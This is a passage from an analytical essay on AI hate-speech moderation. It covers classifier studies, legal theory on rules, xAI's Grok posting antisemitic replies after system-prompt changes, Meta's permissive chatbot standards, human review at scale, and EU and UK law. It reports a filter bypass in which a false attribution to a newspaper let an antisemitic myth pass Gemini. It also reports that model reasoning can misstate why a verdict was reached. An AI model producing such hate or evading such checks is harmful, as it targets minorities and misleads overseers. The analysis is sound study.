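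Patel and colleagues also examined 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong. Some of the errors had nothing to do with definitions. The models flagged tweets in which "likes" was misspelled as a slur for Jews, and one about the baseball player Kiké Hernández. About a quarter of the 260 involved quotations or news reports. Other cases are less clear. All eight models flagged a tweet claiming that Israeli weapons are used for genocide, although the annotators had not considered it antisemitic. None flagged a tweet about a Palestinian journalist who lost her job, which the annotators had labelled antisemitic. The annotators could open links and look at images and replies, so they may have had information the models lacked.

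Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested whether changing the definition of hate speech changes a model's verdicts. Both used small, old models, but their designs are useful. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B judge 3,728 sentences from an extended version of HateCheck under each of seven definitions. The definitions were based on platform rules, Croatian law and academic theory.

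Llama misclassified 355 sentences under all seven definitions, and Qwen misclassified 228. More than half of these sentences quoted or mentioned hate to condemn it, such as one calling it horrible to describe women as cockroaches. Even under a definition that explicitly excluded references to hate speech, Llama correctly classified only 22% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, and Qwen 47%. These errors are not evidence for premise 5, because the rule was clear and the models failed to apply it.

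Compared with a basic definition, the Croatian definition, which covers public incitement to violence or hatred, made Llama flag more sentences and Qwen far fewer. Qwen missed 469 of the 2,563 hateful sentences, up from 133 with the basic definition. But Dragomir used the same labels for every definition, and an insult need not be incitement, so some of Qwen's apparent misses may be correct readings of Croatian law.

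In *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, Bunovska (2026) avoided that problem by relabelling the sentences for each of six definitions. Supplying a definition changed 5–10% of the verdicts of two models with about 3 billion parameters each, and never raised F1 by as much as 0.05. Most of the changes corrected mistakes, but 62% of Qwen's changes under Meta's policy introduced new ones. The Bulgarian legal text she used does not protect people on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. Given that text, the models still flagged 54% and 77% of the sentences it did not cover.

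Newer and larger models are probably much better at this, as their close agreement under Berlin and Swanda's detailed definitions suggests. They still have room to improve on harder tests. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time, and OpenAI's internal tool 52.2%. This measure is harsh, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 47%.

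OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy it was given, so that reasoning may not show why the model reached its verdict.

### Speed limits and vehicles in the park

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Legislators make nearly all the decisions in advance when they write a rule, so a police officer only has to check the driver's speed. With a standard, the officer and later a judge decide what was reasonable on, say, a wet road at night. Rules are more predictable but cruder. This speed limit would allow driving at 49 in thick fog but prohibit 51 on an empty road.

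A ban on comparing ethnic groups to insects is close to a rule, while a ban on demeaning language is close to a standard. Premise 5 is obviously true of standards, since they leave decisions open by design. A company could try to avoid leaving decisions open by writing only rules.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that no written rule can settle every case. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of rules their "open texture". Adding rules about how to interpret the first one cannot remove all the doubt, because they use general words too.

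Hart's deeper point was that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not imagine. Whoever wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet and had cars in mind. If a child arrives with a motorised toy car, someone has to choose between the child's fun and other visitors' quiet. Studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not settle the matter, because the rule-makers never made that choice.

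A policy writer who bans comparing people to insects and diseases may never have thought about a user who calls immigrants "malware". The writer can add malware to the list the next day, and policy-prompted models have an advantage here because the change can take effect without retraining. The number of undecided cases can fall quickly, but only because someone keeps deciding them.

Longer policies also create more opportunities for clauses to conflict. Ten clauses form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs will never conflict, but a policy writer cannot check them all by eye. Facebook's hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 at the end of 2024, before Meta cut it to roughly 1,300.

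### "Rules by the millions"

Those word counts come from *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026), an article by three legal scholars and a computer scientist. They argue that platforms increasingly publish rules but use language models that enforce them more like standards. A model weighs context, tone and associations it learned in training, so a user who has read the published rule cannot be sure what the model will do. This also shifts power from the people who draft the policy to those who build the model.

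They suggest that such models may need a third category besides rules and standards, "rules by the millions". On this account, a model judging a hostile post about "Zionists" draws on millions of learned patterns, each acting as a tiny rule. Together, these patterns are as flexible as a standard but work mechanically, and nobody can trace which of them decided the outcome.

Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a one-line definition of hate speech and a sentence claiming that Jews own nearly all major American television channels. Gemini classified the sentence as hate speech, but not when they attributed the claim to the New York Times. When they attributed it to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, Gemini again classified it as hate speech. Someone could apparently get an antisemitic myth past this filter by falsely attributing it to a newspaper.

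Keydar and colleagues conclude that the model responds reliably to relevant context and stays stable when irrelevant details change, but three versions of one sentence cannot establish that. The one-line definition was also closer to a standard than a rule, so the experiment shows how Gemini interprets a vague instruction but not how it applies a detailed one. Meta announced in May 2025 that it was testing language models trained on its own rules, but the experiment did not include them. A better test would give a model a rule that specifies when quoting an antisemitic claim is acceptable, then vary the source across hundreds of sentences.

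The idea that a model contains millions of tiny rules is so far a metaphor. Even if it is accurate, the number of parts in a machine does not determine whether its behaviour follows a rule. A pocket calculator contains thousands of transistors and still follows the rules of addition. Researchers can measure whether a model follows a policy by checking its verdicts against that policy, without examining the model's internals.

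The measurements partly support Keydar and colleagues. The models in Dragomir's thesis flagged sentences that a definition expressly excluded, and those in Bunovska's mostly applied much the same notion of hate speech whatever text they received. Berlin and Swanda's results suggest the opposite for newer models with very detailed instructions. Some systems therefore do have a gap between published and enforced rules, but Keydar and colleagues' article does not show that the gap is built into language models or how large it is on any platform.

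### A perfect policy-follower

Suppose engineers closed the gap completely by building a machine that takes any policy and any text. If the policy determines an answer, the machine immediately gives that answer and its true reason. If not, the machine reports that the policy doesn't determine one.

A model that applied a written policy reliably would remove much of what people dislike about moderation today. It would stop making errors with quoted hate speech and would treat users in Manila and Boston alike. If it refused a forum moderator's request, the moderator could see which clause was responsible. Policy writers could test a draft on a million old conversations to see what it would block, and find most of the conflicts before publishing it.

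The model would apply a bad policy just as accurately as a good one. If a government instructed it to flag every joke about the king, it would do so quickly and consistently, and explain its decisions well. Its accuracy would therefore be no reason to prefer one author's policy to another's.

The machine would also keep returning cases to the people who wrote the policy. Suppose one clause forbids the chatbot to write slurs and another requires it to translate historical documents faithfully. A history teacher's request for a translation of a Nazi pamphlet falls under both, so the machine reports a conflict. If the writers add that translation takes priority, that conflict will not come back to them. A different problem arises when an online group starts using the name of a fruit as an insult for a minority. A fixed list of slurs would not include the new term, while a ban on "terms used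 as slurs" does not specify how many people must use a word that way, or for how long, before it counts.

A sceptic could reply that the model should fill these gaps by predicting what the policy's writers would decide. This might work well for most gaps. But the writers may disagree with one another, or have no view until they have argued about the case. A company that accepts the model's guess has chosen to delegate the decision, and can reasonably be asked to defend the result. Premise 5 still holds in this form, but for a much smaller share of cases than current errors suggest.

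### Letting everyone set their own policy

If a model can apply any policy, perhaps people don't need to agree on one. Each user, forum or country could write its own, and the company would supply only the model. gpt-oss-safeguard already lets developers write their own policies. A gay men's forum could allow a reclaimed slur that a school's homework app would block, and an archive could permit translations of hateful pamphlets. Communities like these often know better than a distant company what their members find hurtful.

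The main objection, as with letting users choose their own juries, is that a target of hate does not choose the speaker's settings. People on a social network can filter abusive posts out of their own feeds, but no filter can take down an insulting note that a neighbour had a chatbot write, or stop the rest of the street from reading it.

Forums have a similar problem. A forum that exists to despise a minority can also write a policy, and its members will be happy with the results, but the people they despise had no say in it because they are not members.

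One advantage of setting policies by country is that a legislature, unlike a company, may have a democratic mandate. But a national law can leave out the people who most need protection. In Bunovska's comparison, the Croatian text covers any group, listed or not, while the Bulgarian one leaves out sexual orientation. A chatbot that followed these texts would refuse to write abuse about gay people for a user in Zagreb but write it for a user in Sofia. A gay man in Sofia can vote, but he may always be outvoted on this question. The user in Sofia could also send the abuse to someone in Zagreb.

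A company could answer most of these objections by setting a minimum that no user, forum or country may lower. Setting one for the agreed core would be fairly easy, but the company would still have to decide whether the minimum covers the sentence about Ruritanians.

Settings that only make a chatbot stricter are easier to defend when people choose them for themselves. Someone who never wants to see a slur, even in a translation, can ask for that without limiting what a historian can see. A government that makes the chatbot stricter for everyone in the country restricts people who didn't choose the setting, which is harder to defend, particularly if it wants to block criticism of itself.

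## When the cause is a company's decision: Grok and Meta

A company that sets a minimum standard for its chatbot can also lower it, or weaken it by accident. In 2025, people at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and at Meta wrote instructions or rules that led to hateful output or permitted it. A better classifier might still have prevented the harm, so the sceptic's view needs testing against each case.

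### Grok's posts of 8 July 2025

Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post, and Grok replies publicly. Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, but Grok's answers sometimes annoyed him. When Grok wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". The answer was correct, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

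Musk promised to overhaul Grok and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, as Czopek (2025) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". That weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

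The following Tuesday, 8 July, Grok commented on a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok drew attention to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character. Some users were provoking it, but it made other Nazi references unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

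xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day and paused Grok's replies. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

### xAI's explanation and its critics

Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Later that week, xAI explained in more detail that an update to code upstream of Grok had brought back old instructions the company no longer meant to use. They were live for 16 hours, starting at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI blamed three of them for making Grok match the tone of extremist posts instead of refusing to join in. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company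 xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model.

xAI identified the three instructions partly through ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. This is a sensible method, and the timing also fits. The new public instructions had been in place since the weekend, but the posts about Hitler came within hours of Monday night's update. However, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on the same day that it paused Grok, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the two sets of instructions. They have only xAI's summary of its experiments.

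The Decoder calls the explanation a flimsy excuse and traces the posts to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok. It notes that Grok 4, the version released on 9 July, searched for Musk's posts when dealing with subjects such as immigration and abortion. That is good evidence of Musk's influence on the model, but it doesn't show that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. In its revised prompt, xAI again told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, this time if empirical evidence supported them. The company either believed its own explanation or valued the instruction enough to accept the risk.

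Even if xAI is right that the instruction was restored by accident, someone at the company had once deliberately written that Grok was not afraid to offend people. The instruction cannot be the whole cause, because a model with stronger refusal training would probably have declined to match a neo-Nazi's tone regardless of its prompt. Grok also came last in ADL's antisemitism index, which tested it after xAI's fixes. This suggests that the prompt was not its only weakness, although failing to challenge hateful ideas is different from volunteering them. In ADL's 2026 test, Grok 4.1's Persian answer about Donald Trump was evasive, but much milder than the posts of July 2025.

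xAI had already had trouble with its prompts twice that year. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Neither measure prevented the July episode, perhaps because the old instructions came back through a change to other code.

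### Would a filter have stopped the posts?

An output filter that worked independently of the system prompt might well have stopped the worst of the July posts. Recommending camps for Jews falls within the agreed core of hate speech, and classifiers could already be very good at catching open hatred in 2020. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account announced that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Either xAI had no such check before then or the one it had was inadequate.

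Blocking these replies would also have been compatible with Musk's wish for a less cautious chatbot. A reasonably good classifier would surely have scored the reply about camps above even a lenient company's threshold for blocking, and it could still have allowed rude remarks about politicians and harsh criticism of immigration policy.

A classifier would have been less reliable on "every damn time". The phrase contains no slur or group name, so the classifier would need to recognize the meme and have access to the surname elsewhere in the thread. But a filter that caught only the open praise of Hitler could have alerted xAI's staff to a sudden rise in blocked replies. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, and the instructions stayed live until about 3 p.m. If xAI was using Pacific time, Grok kept running for at least three hours after the company noticed the problem, though staff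 could have switched it off without a classifier.

A hate speech filter would have helped much less with the May episode. In the reply about a baseball player's pay that Czopek quotes, Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" and said South African courts had rejected it. The reply was misleading and had nothing to do with baseball, but it didn't attack a group, so a test for relevance would have been more useful. That month Grok also used the sort of polite language that classifiers often miss when it wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

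A company decides whether a filter runs and what it blocks, which is the usual reply to the argument for filters. But a company's failure to use a filter doesn't show that filters don't work, so the July posts are poor evidence that classifiers are too weak. The posts also have little bearing on premise 1, because nearly everyone would put them on the same side of the boundary. They more directly support the conclusion that technical safeguards cannot settle moderation alone, because suitable technology existed and people at xAI were responsible for deciding whether to use it, how to test an update and when to shut Grok down.

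### Meta's standards for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It contained more than 200 pages of rules for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Under one rule, if a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift covering her breasts with her hands, the chatbot could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

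Meta's standards banned hate speech but let the chatbot "create statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". One response they allowed was a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people". Such a paragraph is hate speech under the UN's working definition, however politely worded, so Meta was evidently using the term more narrowly.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said passages allowing romantic conversations with children were erroneous and that the company had removed them. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters raised, and it did not comment on the one about race. Its silence makes it hard to tell whether the exception was a considered policy or a drafting mistake that several departments missed.

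As Reuters reported it, the exception did not depend on the user's purpose. A possible defence is that a student preparing to rebut a racist argument may need to see it set out, and that the standards described what was acceptable, not necessarily what was "ideal or even preferable". The legal scholar Evelyn Douek told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race, and distinguished between a company letting a user post troubling content and producing it itself.

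A better classifier would not have changed the outcome. If Meta's contractors labelled examples according to the standards, a better classifier trained on their labels would only allow such paragraphs more reliably. An outside tester who got the model to produce one would count it as a false negative, while Meta's own evaluation would count it as a correct decision. Meta could have bought a classifier from a company with stricter rules, but it would then have been adopting that company's rules.

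The standards show what Meta permitted but not how often its chatbots wrote such things. Stone acknowledged that the company had inconsistently enforced its rules on conversations with minors, and it may have enforced its rules on race no more consistently.

### Meta's new rules for users' posts

In January 2025, Meta changed the rules for what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users write these posts, so the results are not direct evidence about chatbots, but they show what can happen when a company changes its boundary and its thresholds at the same time.

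*Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) explains that Meta's section on "hate speech" became one on "hateful conduct". Meta deleted a statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and explicitly allowed users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Holocaust denial and blackface remained banned, according to Fortune (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* reports that the Oversight Board later said Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not published any prior review of their effect on human rights.

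In July 2026, an Australian royal commission on antisemitism examined internal Meta documents. According to *Meta documents on allowed 'offensive' speech scrutinized at Australian inquiry* (Maguire, 2026), the documents listed "immigrants are criminals" and "Black people are more violent than whites" among the statements users may post. Meta told the commission that it distinguishes offensive speech from content likely to cause harm offline. This distinction is closer to the Rabat test, which requires likely harm, than to the UN's working definition. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, testified that the company wanted people to be able to say what others were already saying in Congress and on the news.

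Meta changed its enforcement at the same time. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would "catch less bad stuff" but would also wrongly remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts. This is the trade-off in premise 3. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, turned off some that made too many mistakes, and began to rely more on users' reports for less severe violations.

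Facebook acted on about 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024. In the first quarter of 2025 the number fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). By the third quarter it was 1.2 million, down 79% from the end of 2024. Instagram's figure fell 73% over the same period, from 7.4 million to 2 million, according to data reported by Information Age, an Australian technology publication.

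### Why removals fell

Several causes could have contributed to the fall. The new rules allow some posts that the old ones banned, Meta looks for fewer violations proactively, and its systems now apply a higher confidence threshold before removing content. The amount of hate posted may also have changed. When the royal commission asked Good for a plausible explanation, he answered, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

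Fewer mistakes probably explain only part of the fall. Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. If 20% of the 5.8 million items counted as hateful were mistakes, avoiding them all would have cut the total by about 1.2 million, roughly a quarter of the fall. But Meta's estimate covers many kinds of content, and the error rate for hate speech may have been higher.

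Meta also reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. This figure alone does not show that its classifiers improved, because a company that removes fewer posts will usually make fewer wrongful removals even if its accuracy stays the same. The share of removals that were correct is a more useful measure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook in the first half of 2026, modestly better than the 80% to 90% implied by the earlier estimate, if the two are comparable.

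Meta's main evidence that users are no worse off is that prevalence, its estimate of how often people encounter content that breaks its rules, has stayed about the same in most areas. But prevalence depends on what the rules prohibit. Suppose 100 posts in every 100,000 broke the old rules, and the new rules allow 40 of them. If users then replace 40 harmless posts with ones that break both sets of rules, prevalence measured in posts is still 0.1%, though it would have risen to 0.14% under the old rules.

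Outside groups report worse results. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. ADL reported in April 2026 that Instagram had failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content its researchers had flagged. These findings can be consistent with Meta's, because a campaign group may count posts that Meta now allows. The royal commission had a small piece of evidence that avoids this problem because it relies on Meta's own rules. Meta initially found that four antisemitic posts on Facebook did not break those rules, then reversed all four decisions and removed the posts after a request for review.

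None of this shows whether antisemitism has increased on Meta's platforms. The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism* reports that Meta does not record which group a hateful post targets. Meta therefore could not tell from its own data whether antisemitism had increased.

Good accepted that Meta already has AI tools that could detect antisemitic content at scale, and said the company wanted to use them "responsibly". Meta had also reported in May 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people in some areas of moderation. Meta was acting on far fewer hateful posts while its technology was improving.

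Better classifiers could still have affected the enforcement changes. Good told the commission that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Jewish users had complained to him that Meta was removing posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism. If Meta's systems had reliably recognised counter-speech, the company would have had less reason to stop looking for hateful posts. Accuracy would not have helped with the change to the rules, because even if a classifier recognised every post calling gay people mentally ill, Meta would still have to decide whether to allow them.

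## What human review, appeal and outside oversight add, and their limits

Technical safeguards leave several jobs to people, including deciding whether to allow such posts. Some of these jobs need a small committee and others need thousands of reviewers, so readers learn little from a company's promise of "human oversight" unless the company specifies which job people will do.

| Job | What people decide | Premise it responds to |
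|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | Where the company's boundary lies | 1 (the boundary is disputed) and 2 (systems learn a chosen boundary) |
| Set thresholds | How many harmless answers to block for each hateful one stopped | 3 (sharing out errors is a value judgement) |
| Decide uncertain cases | Whether a rule covers something its writers did not foresee | 5 (written rules leave cases open) |
| Hear appeals | Whether facts the system lacked change the verdict | 4 (some facts are not in the text), sometimes 5 |
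| Audit from outside | Whether the system follows its policy, and whom its errors hurt | 2 and 3 |
| Answer to the law | Whether the company has met its duties | The conclusion, that people must answer for the decision |

Giving someone one of these jobs does not disprove the premise beside it. For example, a committee that writes a rule on immigration jokes has still made a choice.

An expert group advising the EU distinguished three forms of human control in 2019. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision. A human "on the loop" helps to design the system and watches it run. A human "in command" oversees its whole activity, including its effects on society, and decides when to use it. In *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks*, Dietrich (2024) argues that only the "in command" form is feasible for hate speech on large platforms, mainly because of the number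 of decisions.

### A billion messages a day

Suppose people send a chatbot one billion messages a day, and the company passes 0.5% of them, or 5 million, to human reviewers. A reviewer who decides 300 cases in an eight-hour shift has about a minute and a half for each. At that rate, the company needs about 16,700 reviewers at work every day. If each works five days a week, it has to employ about 23,300, or 70,000 if it wants three opinions on each case.

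Reviewing all one billion messages would take 3.3 million people a day, more than the workforce of Walmart, the world's largest private employer. The 0.5% assumption is optimistic, because the classifier in the earlier example, which caught 95% of hateful outputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, would flag about 1.1% of all outputs.

Sampling takes far less labor. Thirty-four reviewers can check 10,000 randomly chosen blocked answers in a day. If they find that 20% were acceptable, the true share among all blocked answers is very probably between 19% and 21%. This is precise enough to show whether a threshold is too strict, and the company can repeat the check for each language or each group that the answers mention.

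Random samples are much worse at finding hate that the classifier missed. In the earlier example, the classifier let through about 989,000 outputs, of which 50 were hateful. A random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of those 50. Auditors therefore have to search where hate is more likely, such as conversations users have reported, and they can't be sure what they have overlooked elsewhere.

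People can govern a chatbot and check samples of its work, but they cannot judge every output. A company could give the 5 million daily cases to a larger model, and this will often be the sensible choice as models improve. The company would still need people to decide what the larger model should count as a mistake.

### Letting machines pick the hard cases

Companies can try to save reviewers' time by letting the system decide clear cases and send people only the difficult ones. Dietrich objects that the system has to recognise which cases are difficult. If it treats a slur as clear proof of hate, it will delete an ironic or critical use of the word without sending it to a reviewer.

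Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested this division of labour in *LLM-C3MOD*, using Korean online comments that native speakers had already labelled as offensive or not. Many languages have few moderators, so they wanted to know whether non-Koreans could help. In a preliminary study, an Indonesian and a German student each judged 16 translated comments and got 9 right. Both thought a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators was offensive. In Korea, "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who served the Japanese colonial government, and condemning them is ordinary.

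In the full system, the language model GPT-4o first searched the web and wrote background notes on names, attitudes and memes that an outsider might not understand. Three copies of GPT-4o then used the notes to judge each comment. Their verdict was final if unanimous. Otherwise, three graduate students, two from Indonesia and one from Germany, read the comment and the notes and decided by majority vote.

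| Who decided | Comments | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models, unanimously | 143 | 112 | 31 |
| The students, after the models disagreed | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| Total | 171 | 133 | 38 |

The system was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone, and people read 83.6% fewer comments than if they had reviewed them all. But 31 of the 38 mistakes never reached a person, because the models had agreed on the wrong answer. Even if the students had made no mistakes, accuracy would have risen only to 82%. This is what Dietrich's objection predicts. Using three different models instead of three copies of one did not help much, because the different models disagreed slightly more often but were also wrong slightly more often when they agreed.

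The students' own contribution is hard to measure. Park and colleagues compare the students' 75% accuracy on the 28 disputed comments with 43% for GPT-4o, but that was the lowest score among the three copies of the model. The other two scored 57% and 61%. GPT-4o working alone averaged 67% on the same comments, about two fewer correct answers than the students. Most of the system's improvement came from comments that no person saw, probably because the notes helped the models. In a separate test on 12 comments, the notes raised people's accuracy from 22% to 61% and the models' from 67% to 92%.

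The samples are tiny and GPT-4o is an old model, so the pattern matters more than the percentages. Background notes seem to help everyone who lacks local knowledge. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that a case is easy.

### The people who do the reviewing

Human reviewers get tired, and they disagree, as annotators do. Even when three reviewers from one city agree, it may be for reasons that people elsewhere would reject. Dietrich notes that people under time pressure tend to "rubber stamp" a machine's decisions, so the company pays for human review but gets little of the benefit. A company can reduce this tendency by hiding the machine's verdict until the reviewer has decided. Park and colleagues did something similar by keeping verdicts out of the background notes.

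Human review can also harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said that reading and watching abusive material had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and that OpenAI had used the labelled text to build a filter for ChatGPT. A safeguard that looks automatic to its users may therefore have depended on distressing human work.

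Better models can take over some of that reading, which is a strong argument for automation. Companies can also pay reviewers properly, limit their hours and offer counselling. But somebody still has to look at new kinds of abuse before a company can write a rule about them.

Human review can also expose private conversations with chatbots. A man who asks how to respond to a homophobic insult may type the insult and mention that his family doesn't know he is gay. If a classifier flags the slur, a stranger may read the whole conversation. Systems that flag quoted hate speech as if the user were expressing it would expose targets of abuse to this more than most people. A company can delete names and show reviewers only the flagged sentence, but reviewers then lose the context that human review was meant to consider.

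### Appealing against an answer that was never written

Appeals avoid part of this problem, since the user chooses to show the conversation to a reviewer and can add information the system lacked. A historian could supply the archive reference for a pamphlet, for instance. Appeals also let users point out errors that every model made, which Park and colleagues' system could not detect.

On social networks, appeals work only because most people don't make them. Meta's Oversight Board received about 20,000 cases after it started work in October 2020 and accepted six in its first three months, according to figures that Dietrich cites. By April 2024 it had reassessed 115. The Board chooses cases that may affect many others, so its influence extends beyond those 115, but almost no one who appeals to it gets a decision. Dietrich adds that people who distrust the process, or don't know how to use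 it, are less likely to complain. They may belong to the groups whose speech is most often misjudged.

Users seldom have a right to appeal a chatbot's refusal. Their usual remedy is to rephrase the request and submit it to the same system. If the chatbot gives a partial answer without saying what it left out, users may not know there is anything to contest.

The company could afford a proper appeal process if few people used it. If the chatbot refused 1% of its billion daily messages and users appealed one refusal in a thousand, there would be 10,000 appeals a day. Reviewers who each handled 20 a day could spend more than 20 minutes on each appeal, and the company would need 500 of them working each day. The wait would not be worthwhile for someone who wanted a joke, but a novelist or a historian might be glad to have an answer by the next day.

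Appeals would still come almost entirely from users whose requests were refused. A Roma family who receive an abusive leaflet do not know which chatbot wrote it, and they can't appeal against a conversation they never saw. A company that corrected its system only in response to appeals would learn about needless refusals but very little about harmful answers, so it would also need audits to find those.

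### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of social networks some rights to challenge moderation decisions. A service that removes or demotes a user's post must give reasons. Online platforms, except small ones, must also run a complaints system and may not decide complaints using only automated tools. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body.

These rules assume that the user has posted something. A chatbot that declines to translate a pamphlet hasn't removed a post, so the history teacher probably has no right under them to be given reasons or to complain. The Act's duties to manage risk do cover ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. This category is for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra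 duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

These duties include risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, data access and public reporting (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). They apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. It is less clear how far they cover a joke that ChatGPT writes without searching, and the Commission will have to settle many such questions through its supervision.

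The Act requires companies to consider both the spread of illegal content and the effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so OpenAI can't meet its duties simply by refusing more. But the Act doesn't specify how many wrongful refusals are acceptable for each piece of illegal hate speech prevented. The company still makes the value judgement in premise 3, but auditors and a regulator now examine its reasoning.

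Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them, override their decisions and stop them. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists eight areas of high-risk use, and Dietrich points out that moderating hate speech on social networks is not among them. The European Parliament wanted to add the recommendation systems of social media platforms, but negotiators dropped the proposal in the final talks. The Commission can add new uses only within the eight areas, so covering moderation would probably take an amendment.

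Dietrich favours such an amendment because wrongly deleting a post restricts freedom of expression. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because their users can still write and publish what they like. A stop button and someone ready to press it would still have helped xAI in July 2025, when Grok kept posting for hours after staff noticed the problem.

Dietrich proposes a regime in which independent experts would regularly review appeals and random samples of deletions, and the company would have to correct any patterns of error. Individual users would have no right to a human decision. He accepts that this leaves some violations of their rights without a remedy, but argues that an occasional mistaken deletion is less serious than classical censorship because it affects people arbitrarily and leaves them free to speak on other occasions.

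That defence needs some care with chatbots because their mistakes may not be arbitrary. If a model has learned to treat every request for a bigoted character's dialogue as hateful, it will refuse one novelist after another. The review could find this pattern, and retraining could then help all of them, while a successful appeal might help only the novelist who made it.

### Which chatbots British law covers

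Britain's Online Safety Act regulates services on which users share content, search services and services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), the Act does not apply to a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, cannot search several websites or databases and cannot produce pornography. Even where the Act covers a chatbot, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot writes. An illegal text may therefore fall under the Act if users share it on X but not if the standalone Grok app writes it in a private conversation without searching the web.

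Services covered by Britain's Online Safety Act must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. In its codes of practice, Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends easy-to-find complaints processes and moderation teams with adequate resources and training. British law therefore promotes human oversight, though mainly on services built around users' posts. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

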